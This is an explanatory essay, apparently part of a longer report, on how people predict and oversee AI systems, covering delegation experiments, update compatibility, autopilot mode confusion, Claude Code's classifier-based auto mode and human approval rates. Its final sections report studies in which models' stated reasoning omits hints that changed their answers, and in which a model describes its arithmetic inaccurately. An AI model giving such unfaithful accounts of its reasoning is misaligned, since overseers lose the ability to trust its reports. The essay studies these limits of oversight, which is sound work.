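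The researchers then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Each participant tried to solve ten questions and estimated the chance that ChatGPT or the person got each one right. The instructions never mentioned difficulty, and neither group knew about the other. When a question was ten points harder for people, estimates fell by 6.6 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest questions, which was too high, and about 65% on the hardest, which was too low.

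Difficulty matters less for a very able agent, and participants thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics than people, with average estimates of 80% for ChatGPT and 64% for people. The shallower slope therefore does not show that they projected only half of human difficulty onto ChatGPT. Dreyfuss and Raux also looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people. These participants' estimates for people fell by 3.5 points for every ten points of difficulty, nearly the same as the estimates for ChatGPT. Participants may have thought of ChatGPT much like a person who is very good at mathematics. The comparison is only suggestive, because estimates close to 100% have little room to vary and any group of optimists will tend to show a shallow slope.

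Whether the participants were wrong depends on the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux also gave the questions to Bard, a Google chatbot of the time, and its success rate fell by about three points for every ten points of human difficulty. Participants had predicted almost exactly this slope for ChatGPT, where it was wrong.

In the second part of the experiment, participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of answering a hard question correctly, learned whether it had answered a different question correctly, and then estimated again. As the model predicts, a success raised their estimates more if that other question was hard for people, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy. The fitted slopes imply that a success on a hard question raised estimates about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, but that a failure on an easy question lowered them only about 5 points more than a failure on a hard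 one. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people also reason directly from one task to a similar one. Because participants were predicting a hard question, a failure on another hard question may have seemed especially relevant, which would narrow the gap between easy and hard failures.

### Using AI for everything or nothing

Wrong estimates do harm when they lead people to give work to the wrong agent. In their next experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux built two sets of questions from the same test. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants saw 60 questions one at a time, chose either a random person or the AI to answer each, and learned whether the answer was correct. They then decided who should answer ten more questions from each set. The expected number of correct answers for each decision can be calculated from the success rates.

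| Plan | Easy questions | Hard questions | Total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People for everything | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| AI for everything | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| AI for easy questions only | 6.6 | 2.3 | 8.9 |
| AI for hard questions only | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |

The best plan is to use the AI only for hard questions, but someone who fully projects human difficulty onto it will not stick to that plan. Suppose she tries. She sees the AI solve 66% of questions that most people get wrong and concludes that it is far more able than they are. By the equation from the trivia study, an agent with that much ability should solve about 96% of the easy questions, so she gives it those too. It solves only 66% of them. She still has to explain both results with a single level of ability, and the level that fits best implies that the AI solves about 90% of easy questions and 42% of hard ones. Both figures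 are higher than people's, so she keeps using the AI for everything.

Someone who starts with a low opinion of the AI and never uses it will see nothing to change her mind. Dreyfuss and Raux prove more generally that, for a person who fully projects human difficulty onto AI, using AI for nothing is always a stable choice, using it for everything is stable if the AI does well enough on the two sets combined, and using it for only one set is never stable. They also show that as AI improves, such a person will adopt it too late and then use it for too much. In this experiment, using the AI for everything gives 1.2 fewer correct answers out of 20 than the best plan, while never using it gives 4.3 fewer.

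Dreyfuss and Raux expected people to project less onto an AI that seemed less human. They introduced 59 participants to "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo whose example answers appeared as if someone were typing them. Another 58 read about a "black box" in deliberately impersonal language. In the Morgan group, 34% used the AI for everything and 55% chose the best plan, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box group.

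In an earlier round with 309 participants, the neutral description also reduced over-adoption but did not make the best plan more common. Many of those participants wrongly thought that people did better on the hard set. For the second round, the researchers labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school".

These results only partly support the theory. Most participants in both groups chose a plan that someone who fully projected human difficulty onto the AI would abandon, and by the end their average estimates showed little projection. The Morgan group first expected the AI to solve 89% of the easy set and 79% of the hard set, but after 60 questions they lowered those estimates to 71% and 70%. They expected people to solve 72% of the easy set, so by their own estimates it hardly mattered who answered those questions. The black-box group's final estimates for the easy set were 61% for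 the AI and 69% for people, which gave them a clearer reason to use people.

The neutral description may therefore have worked largely by making the AI seem less impressive. Dreyfuss and Raux found that the effect on over-adoption remained at about 20 percentage points when they adjusted for participants' initial estimates, but participants no longer held those estimates when they made their final choice.

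### Mistakes no person would make

People may also judge an AI's mistakes as they would a person's. Someone who misunderstands a question usually answers a similar one, so a wildly irrelevant answer suggests that they are confused or not listening. Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people draw the same conclusion about Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey uses a numerical measure of text similarity to find the stored question closest to the user's. It then shows the answer to that stored question, which the site's staff have checked, so a typical mistake is a good answer to a different question.

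For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or on brands of baby food. Dreyfuss and Raux asked parents to rate many such mistakes and picked pairs in which both answers were equally useless but one mistake was much more like one a reasonable person would make. They then showed five real exchanges to 905 people who had young children, were expecting a child or were trying to conceive. The first three answers were useful and the last two were useless. About half the participants saw the more reasonable mistake from each pair, and the rest saw the less reasonable one.

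Participants' estimates of how often Dewey would answer correctly fell 80% more after unreasonable mistakes than after reasonable ones. At the end, everyone could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen unreasonable mistakes, 39% chose Dewey, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used it.

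Dreyfuss and Raux argue that participants read too much into Dewey's stranger mistakes, since parents rate most of its answers as highly useful. The ratings show that a good system can make strange mistakes, but not that strange and ordinary mistakes are equally informative about Dewey. A stronger test would check whether Dewey performs any worse on questions like those it answered strangely.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, also expected people to rely less on an AI that fails at easy tasks than on one that fails at hard tasks, but found no clear difference in use. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new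 diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the failures were on simple diagrams and 25 cents when they were on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a questionnaire, however, participants lowered their general opinion of AI's usefulness somewhat more after failures on simple diagrams.

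A difference between the two studies may explain this. People in the mathematics experiment saw one result and had to guess the others from it. People in the diagram study saw ten results in rough order of difficulty, so they could notice that the tool failed on simple diagrams and allow for it. The diagrams also had only three to seven boxes, so a person could have drawn any of them, and a failure on the most complex may have been nearly as surprising as a failure on the simplest.

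Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may be comfortable with an AI that fails differently from a person, as long as the pattern of failures is clear. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) uses economic theory to reach a similar view, that adoption depends on both a system's average quality and whether users can find out where it is reliable.

### How well human difficulty predicts AI success now

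GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and newer evidence is mixed. Over a wide enough range of tasks, how hard a task is for people is a good guide to how hard it is for AI. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on 170 software and research tasks that took between one second and 30 hours. The logarithm of the human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in AI models' average success. The reviewer is right to expect more failures on tasks that take a day than on tasks that take a minute. But much of the fit comes from the wide range of task lengths and from averaging over models as old as GPT-2. Tasks that took people equally long varied widely in difficulty for the models.

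How well human difficulty predicts AI difficulty also depends on which people are doing the job. Kwa and colleagues gave AI agents some jobs from work on their own organisation's software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to do these jobs as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would suggest. A reviewer who knows her program well may therefore be too optimistic about an AI if she judges a job by how long it would take her. A newcomer's time would be a better guide.

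Length also seems to matter more for AI than for people. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) estimates that the success rate of recent models falls from 80% to 50% when tasks become about five times longer, while for people the same fall takes tasks about 25 times longer. Participants in the mathematics experiment thought that difficulty mattered about half as much for ChatGPT as for a person. An overseer with that belief would probably expect too few failures on long software jobs.

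The relationship is weaker for other kinds of work. *HUME* (2025) compared people and language models on 19 combinations of language task and language. The rank correlation between human and model performance averaged 0.52 and was 0.47 for GPT-5. A correlation of 1 would mean that ordering the tasks by human score and by model score gave the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship between the two orders.

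Some tasks reverse the human order of difficulty. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that in one set of word puzzles, 83% of people spotted "loll" but models missed it 98% of the time. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 models on tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work. The models always added correctly, though economists have usually considered addition demanding, but they struggled to count the zeros in a large grid.

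The gap was even wider in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a July test of visual tasks such as counting faces or tangled loops. Three people averaged 96%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 11% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Newer models may do better. Researchers often look for such tasks, so these reversals are probably less common in ordinary work than in published tests. But they also occur in practical tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 12% success rate for robots at real household tasks.

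On this evidence, how hard a job is for people is more useful for predicting which jobs will be harder for an AI than for interpreting its failures. The reviewer can reasonably expect the database job to be harder for the agent than the renaming job. But if she concludes from the missed twelfth place that the agent is bad at databases, she is also assuming that both jobs depend on one general ability. Claude Fable 5 failed nearly all of the visual tasks although it was among the strongest models at reasoning and coding, so anyone who judged its general ability by its counting would have badly underrated it as a programmer.

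A single scale of difficulty is doubtful even within programming. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a November test of coding agents on about 100 tasks, found a correlation of only 0.42 between the task scores of its two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Their scores differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT on six. Some of this difference is luck, since each model attempted each task only five times. But if task difficulty differs this much between the two models, no single ranking, human or otherwise, can be very accurate for both.

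### Oneself or people in general

Human projection seems to conflict with the trivia experiment, in which people's estimates of an AI's score depended little on their estimates of their own. The two findings are compatible if people judge ability and difficulty separately, perhaps basing an AI's ability on their beliefs about computers and a task's difficulty on what they know about people. The participants who predicted ChatGPT's mathematics answers seem to have done this. They rated it above a person at every level of difficulty, yet expected it to do worse as the questions got harder for people. Kelly and colleagues' anchored account likewise changes the ability but keeps the participant's own sense of difficulty. It fitted the data best, by a small margin, for participants who never saw the AI's scores.

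Feedback also had similar effects in the two studies. Kelly and colleagues' participants seemed to form a separate view of what was hard for the AI once they saw its scores. After 60 questions, Dreyfuss and Raux's participants had largely stopped expecting the AI to do worse on the hard set. One result from the trivia study still fits poorly. Participants who saw no scores and thought they had done badly on a set barely lowered their estimates for the AI. This may be because each set contained 12 questions, which would average out much of the difference in difficulty. The mathematics questions, by contrast, ranged from ones everybody solved to ones nearly everybody failed.

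The mathematics experiment does not show whether participants based their predictions on what they found hard themselves or on what people in general find hard. Each participant tried to solve a question before predicting the AI's answer, and a question that most people failed was usually one that the participant had struggled with too. Dreyfuss and Raux recorded these attempts, so one could compare participants who faced the same question. If those who got it wrong expected less of ChatGPT than those who got it right, their own experience must have affected their predictions, though perhaps only as a sign of what was hard for everyone.

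Human projection could come from simulating a typical person or from a rule about what people find hard, and the delegation experiment slightly favours a rule. Participants read six examples from each set, without having to solve them, and learned how often people had solved one of them. In the first round, many misjudged which set was harder for people. In the second round, they saw the same examples with the labels "grade school" and "high school", and at the start of that round they expected the AI to do 10 to 12 points worse on the hard set. They seem to have learned from the labels what they had not learned from reading the questions, as we would expect if they were relying on a general belief that more advanced mathematics is harder.

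## Generalising from an AI's record, and after the system changes

The reviewer has now watched the coding agent do dozens of jobs. She can use this record to predict how well it will do the next one, without relying on what she or other people would find hard. But she has to judge which past jobs resemble the new one, and whether the system has changed since it did them.

### From one answer to the next

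*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies what people infer from seeing a model answer a single question. Its "human generalization function" takes that question and the model's answer as input and returns the person's belief that the model would answer some other question correctly. Someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem may expect it to manage elementary mathematics, but will probably infer nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

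The researchers collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and economics to logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then gave a new estimate. When the researchers paired questions at random, most estimates did not change, so they trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs in later rounds.

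People generalised in fairly consistent ways. BERT could distinguish pairs that changed beliefs from pairs that did not with an AUROC of 0.81. Wrong answers affected people more than right ones. Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT's predicted chance of a change in belief averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, a right answer to a basic question about colour would barely change people's confidence in an AI's knowledge of chemistry, but a wrong answer probably would. We would expect this if people judge how hard a question is for an AI by how hard it is for humans.

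These habits can make a more capable model riskier to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Suppose a user gives the first model ten arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. She sees the second model solve some multivariable calculus and assumes it can do any mathematics. She gives it ten questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, and it gets 20 right and 10 wrong. If a right answer is worth $1 and a wrong one costs nothing, she earns $10 from the first model and $20 from the second. If a wrong answer costs $10, she still earns $10 from the first but loses $80 on the second.

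The researchers looked for this effect in eight language models by scoring how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. They gave wrong answers more weight for more cautious users. For a user who relies on a model when she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, and a small model called Alpaca had the worst, 0.466. For a user who requires 99%, the two swapped places, with Alpaca best at 0.392 and GPT-4 worst at 0.379.

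This reversal is small. At the 99% setting, nearly all the weight falls on questions that the model gets wrong, so the score is roughly how much people doubt, on average, that the model will get those questions right. The scores imply that people gave every model a little over a 60% chance of being right on the questions it failed, and GPT-4 only a point or two more than Alpaca. The score also ignores how often each model fails. GPT-4 fails less often, so someone who put the same questions to both models would probably have lost less with GPT-4. The beliefs in this test were also BERT's estimates of what people would think. The safer conclusion is that people were no better at anticipating the failures of the strongest model than those of the weakest.

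### Failure patterns that people can learn

Participants in that survey saw one answer at a time, while a regular user sees many and can look for a pattern in the failures. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested which patterns people can find. They hired online workers to play a game in which an AI called Marvin labelled objects of various shapes, colours and sizes on an assembly line as defective or not. A worker could accept Marvin's label, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that always gave the right label but earned nothing. The true labels were random, so workers could learn when Marvin made mistakes but not how to judge the objects themselves.

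In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker lost money on a small red circle and learned to override Marvin on those. She then lost money on small blue circles, learned to override him on those too, and made another mistake on a red one. After about 45 rounds, she seemed to have realised that colour didn't matter, and she made few mistakes after that. Her early rule was too narrow, but distrusting Marvin on every small object would have been too broad, and she would have earned less on small squares.

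Workers earned more when one description covered all of Marvin's failures, such as "red squares", than when they needed two, such as "red squares and small circles". They earned less when the objects had more visible features, since there were more possible rules to consider. For a given number of features, earnings rose with the number of conditions in a single description, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors becoming more specific.

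It also mattered how consistently Marvin's errors followed the pattern. When Marvin failed on 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the description and on no others, workers still improved with practice. When it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that didn't, they barely improved, and only about half of their choices were correct, whereas a worker who knew the pattern would have been right 85% of the time. The payments may partly explain this. Accepting a label that was right 85% of the time earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, so workers had little to gain from learning when to trust Marvin.

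Each version had only 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying. This probably also removed some who tried and failed to find the pattern, so the results may make learning look easier than it is. Little research since then has compared different patterns of AI error, according to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026).

The coding agent's search tool returns only the first eleven results, so the agent misses places whenever there are more than eleven matches. People should be able to learn such a consistent failure, but the reviewer can do so only if she can see how many matches there were. If she sees only that the agent sometimes misses a place, a regular fault will look random to her. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between the features available to the person and those the AI uses. This mismatch is likely to be common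 with language models, because small differences in wording or context can affect an answer without seeming important to the user.

### When an update moves the errors

A person who has learned where an AI system fails can save effort by checking only that part of its work, but an update can change where the system fails. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor may now make worse decisions about some of them because she still trusts the AI's predictions.

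Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score, the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Suppose the old version of the coding agent gets 80 of 100 jobs right, and the reviewer has learned exactly which kinds of job it fails. She checks those 20 and accepts the other 80 unchecked. The new version gets 90 right, including all 20 that used to fail, but it fails 10 of the 80 that used to succeed. Compatibility is 70 / 80, or 87.5%. If a check costs $1 and an uncaught failure costs $10, as in the earlier example of Ana, Ben and Carla, her costs change as follows.

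| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs done correctly | 80 | 90 |
| Failures among the 20 jobs she checks | 20 | 0 |
| Failures among the 80 jobs she does not check | 0 | 10 |
| Total cost of checks and uncaught failures | $20 | $120 |

The agent makes half as many errors, but the overseer's costs are six times as high. Checking every job, for $100, would now be cheaper for her until she learns which jobs now fail. After that, she can check only those ten, for $10. The harm comes entirely from the jobs she had stopped checking, so an overseer who still checked everything would lose nothing from low compatibility.

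The researchers used the Marvin game to test whether this happens with real people. Marvin was 80% accurate at first, and an update halfway through the 150 rounds raised its accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the update only removed errors. If Marvin had failed on blue squares, for example, it might now fail only on small blue squares. These workers earned more than they would have without an update. For others, the update introduced new errors, and they earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn a new pattern.

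Ordinary training does little to prevent an updated model from making mistakes on cases the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000, and compared the two versions on predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. The retrained versions were all better overall, but they were correct on only 40% to 76% of the cases that the old versions had got right.

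Developers can reduce the problem by changing what they reward in training. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for errors on examples that the old version got right. This could make the new version considerably more compatible with the old one with little loss of accuracy, although pushing compatibility very high made the new version less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the method to individual users, since an update that disrupts one person's expectations may not affect another's. This improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 4% for one group of users and about 60% for another.

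Compatibility is harder to measure for a language model, because the same version can succeed at a job on one run and fail at it on the next. If a system has a 90% chance of success on every job, a second run of the same version will fail about 10% of the jobs that the first run got right, so its measured compatibility will be about 90% even though nothing has changed. A new version's low score is evidence of a real change only if it is lower than the score from running the old version twice.

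### New models and different habits of guessing

Overseers in late 2026 have little time to learn one system before the next arrives. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports July tests comparing Claude Opus 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, the comparison of leading coding agents in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

New models can differ from old ones in their habits as well as their skill. For example, a model that lacks a fact can either acknowledge this or guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses on questions it cannot answer correctly.

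How often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly affects how much an overseer can infer from the fact that it answered. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first guesses on 5% of the other 40 and gives two wrong answers, so about 97% of its answers are right. The second guesses on 60% of the 40 and gives 24 wrong answers, so only about 71% of its answers are right. Someone who learned from the first model that an answer is nearly always correct would be badly wrong about the second, even though both can answer the same number of questions correctly. An update that made a model guess more often could mislead its users in the same way, even if the new version could answer more questions correctly.

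### Mode confusion in the cockpit

A system can also change its behaviour without an update by switching modes, which are settings that determine how it responds to an input. The same button can do different things in different modes. Mode confusion occurs when the user is wrong about which mode the system is in. Researchers have studied it most closely in airline pilots, who supervise an autopilot for much of a flight.

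Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe how a change of autopilot mode contributed to a crash at Bangalore. The pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude entered earlier. Within that range, selecting a lower altitude also switched the autopilot to "open descent", a mode in which the engines idle and the aircraft maintains its speed by descending. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know the aircraft was within that range, and so had no reason to expect a mode change or check the display for one. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

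Sarter and Woods also asked 20 airline pilots to fly a simulated mission that tested their understanding of the automation. When the pilots had to abandon a takeoff, 13 of them did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines, and so did not switch it off. Only four handled the automation without error, and one of these said he had just been following standard procedure. Three pilots could describe the active modes afterwards but had not used that knowledge at the time. In another test, the pilots had to leave the automatic approach mode quickly to avoid a collision. Fourteen of them wrongly believed that at least one ineffective method of doing so would work.

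Most of these errors came from incomplete or false beliefs about a mechanism, namely which button did what in which mode. Pilots could make them without attributing any thoughts to the autopilot, so an overseer who stops seeing an AI system as a person can still predict it badly. One error may be an exception. Several pilots entered a new target for the flight path but did not activate a mode that would follow it, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. Sarter and Woods compare this to instructing a human crew member, who would understand that a new target is something to aim for. But the pilots may simply have forgotten a step, or believed that entering the target was enough.

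*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) concludes that automation surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, its users have gaps in their mental models, and it gives them little feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Flight crews usually noticed a problem from the movement of the aircraft, such as a failure to level off, rather than from the displays that showed the automation's mode. A reviewer who learns of a coding agent's actions from the state of the database is in much the same position.

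### Comparing the pilot's model with the machine's

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, proposed a way to find some of these problems before anyone flies the aircraft. An analyst lists the machine's states and the events that change them, then does the same for a plausible mental model of the machine. A computer tries every sequence of events and reports any that makes the two differ.

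Rushby's example comes from a NASA simulator study of airline crews. One crew had permission to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set this altitude, which armed a function called altitude capture that should stop the climb there. As the aircraft approached 5,000 feet, the autopilot switched to a mode for levelling off smoothly, which disarmed the capture function because it was no longer needed. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling-off mode, and nothing remained to stop the climb. The captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm", although the function had armed and then disarmed itself. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet, where there could have been another aircraft.

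The mental model in Rushby's analysis is a sensible simplification. In this model, once the pilot arms altitude capture, it stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot turns it off. The table compares the model with the machine's behaviour.

| Event | Mental model | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Captain arms altitude capture | Climb will stop at 5,000 feet | Capture armed, so the climb will stop |
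| Aircraft nears 5,000 feet | Climb will stop at 5,000 feet | Capture disarmed, but levelling off has begun, so the climb will stop |
| Captain changes the rate of climb | Climb will stop at 5,000 feet | Levelling off cancelled and capture disarmed, so the climb will continue |

The mental model leaves out the levelling-off mode, but this omission makes no difference until the third step. A pilot could use the model successfully on many flights without finding the error. The computer found this sequence in about a quarter of a second. Rushby then tried a repair that other researchers had suggested, and the program found that it created a new surprise, because pressing the button to hold the current altitude would now disarm the capture function. The machine and the mental model agreed only after two more changes.

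Rushby did not check that his description matched the real autopilot, and he assumed a mental model instead of measuring what pilots believed. The method can therefore show that a reasonable belief would lead to a surprise, but not how many pilots hold that belief. He suggests using it to compare a mental model learned on one aircraft, such as the Airbus A320, with the behaviour of another, such as the A340. This resembles the problem of updating an AI system, except that the analyst can list the new failures in advance.

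Nobody can list the states of a large language model in this way, but the ordinary software around it often has a few well-defined modes. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default mode of its coding agent, Claude Code, for many users. Previously, the agent asked a person for permission to run commands. In the new default, "auto mode", a separate AI system checks commands and blocks those that look dangerous. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. Auto mode also suspends some permission rules that users have written, such as one that lets the agent run any Python program, until the user leaves the mode. A reviewer who thought her rule always applied would be wrong in auto mode and right outside it, much like the pilots. Rushby's method could check such rules.

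### How people supervise as they gain experience

Supervisors also change what they check as they get used to a system. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission to run a command, but reject 39% of the plans it submits before starting work. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate does not show that people are careless. To find out whether people would notice a bad command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

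Anthropic published these results to support auto mode, which it says blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than a reviewer with a real customer database. But the setting alone doesn't easily explain the decline within a session. Fatigue probably contributed, and generalisation may have too, because each harmless request makes the next one seem safer. Fifty harmless commands are weaker evidence of safety than they may seem. If 6% of an agent's commands were dangerous, there would still be an almost 5% chance that the first 50 were all harmless.

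People who have used an agent for months seem to supervise it differently than new users do. New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study from February 2026. The figure is over 40% among people who have used it for at least 750 sessions, according to the website jc-aiwiki. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They do so especially when something seems unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

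These two changes are compatible, because someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing permission, while someone who lets it run has to interrupt. Experienced users may have moved from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble, which would be sensible if they had learned to recognise those signs. The figures do not show whether they interrupt at the right moments. They also do not show that experience caused the change, because people who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

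Knowledge of the job may matter as much as experience with the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which a language model rated how well each user understood the task. Each instruction from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, compared with 12 for an expert. When sessions ran into trouble, experts still reached verified success in 15% of them, and novices in 4%. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. The rating method may account for part of the link between expertise and success, because it considered whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A user who catches an error will look more expert and is also more likely to succeed.

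In the same sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. This fits their habit of questioning plans but approving commands with little scrutiny. A reviewer with these habits would probably notice if the agent planned to drop the odd customer records from the database, but she would be much less likely to notice a search command that returned only eleven results.

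## Taking an AI's words as an account of its reasoning

Suppose the reviewer asks the coding agent how it renamed the setting, and it replies that it searched the program for the old name, checked each match and changed them one by one. She can follow every step, and she would have done the job the same way. She also seems to be able to predict from this explanation how the agent will do the next job.

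Taking a human colleague's words as an account of their reasoning is usually safe. Someone who can describe a method clearly can generally use it, and will probably use it again on a similar job. The listener works through the reasons she has heard, and if she reaches the same conclusion, she assumes that the speaker got there the same way. A simulation theorist would say that she is simulating the speaker, with the speaker's words as inputs. A theory-theorist could say that she is applying a rule, such as that people act for the reasons they give. On either account, reaching the same conclusion shows only that the reasons support it, and they may not be what produced it. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean the degree to which a system's stated reasoning reflects what produced its answer.

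A language model can write such an account before or after it answers. Most leading models now write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before answering. This text can affect the answer because the model has it in context when it writes the answer. An explanation written afterwards, like the agent's reply to the reviewer, cannot affect the answer.

### Carrying the one

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model and used it to map which internal features activate which others. The map shows two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a sum near 92. The other handles only the last digits, using a memorised fact that a number ending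 in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer again within this longer conversation and found the same parallel routes, with no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to add through whatever adjustments made its answers more accurate.

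A reader who believed the explanation would mispredict the system's mistakes. A person who forgets to carry gets 85 instead of 95, and can make this mistake only on sums that need a carry. A system that combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit could be ten too high as easily as ten too low, even on 32 + 41, which needs no carry. A reader who sees only a correct answer cannot tell which method produced it.

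This is one sum in one old model, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. But the unfamiliar arithmetic is probably not unique to that model. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes another model that adds by solving several smaller problems in parallel, such as finding the sum's remainder when divided by 2, 5 and 10.

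In other cases, a model's internal steps are ones a person might give. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas helped activate those for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. An explanation that mentioned Texas would have been largely right, though the model also used a shortcut. A reader cannot tell from an explanation's wording whether the case is more like Dallas or the sum.

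### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

To measure faithfulness on a larger scale, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model mentions it. For example, they might add to a multiple-choice question that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the model then switches to B, the hint evidently affected it, and a faithful account should mention the hint. The best-known study of this kind is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) reports that in earlier tests like these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints as little as 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 as little as 39%.

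Young tested 12 more models, all open-weight, on 498 questions with six types of hint. Where a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning text acknowledged it 39.7% of the time for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. Models acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that invited them to agree with someone, but 35.5% of what Young calls consistency hints.

Which text the overseer reads also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had influenced, also from 12 downloadable models. In 55.4% of cases the reasoning text mentioned the hint but the final answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the influence about two-thirds of the time, compared with about one time in eight for someone who also read the reasoning. The second rate is close to the result for Young's best model, so these rates must depend heavily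 on the choice of models and hints, and perhaps on what researchers count as a mention.

Users of the leading commercial systems often cannot read the full reasoning. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users summaries of it. A summary may omit the sentence that mentioned the hint.

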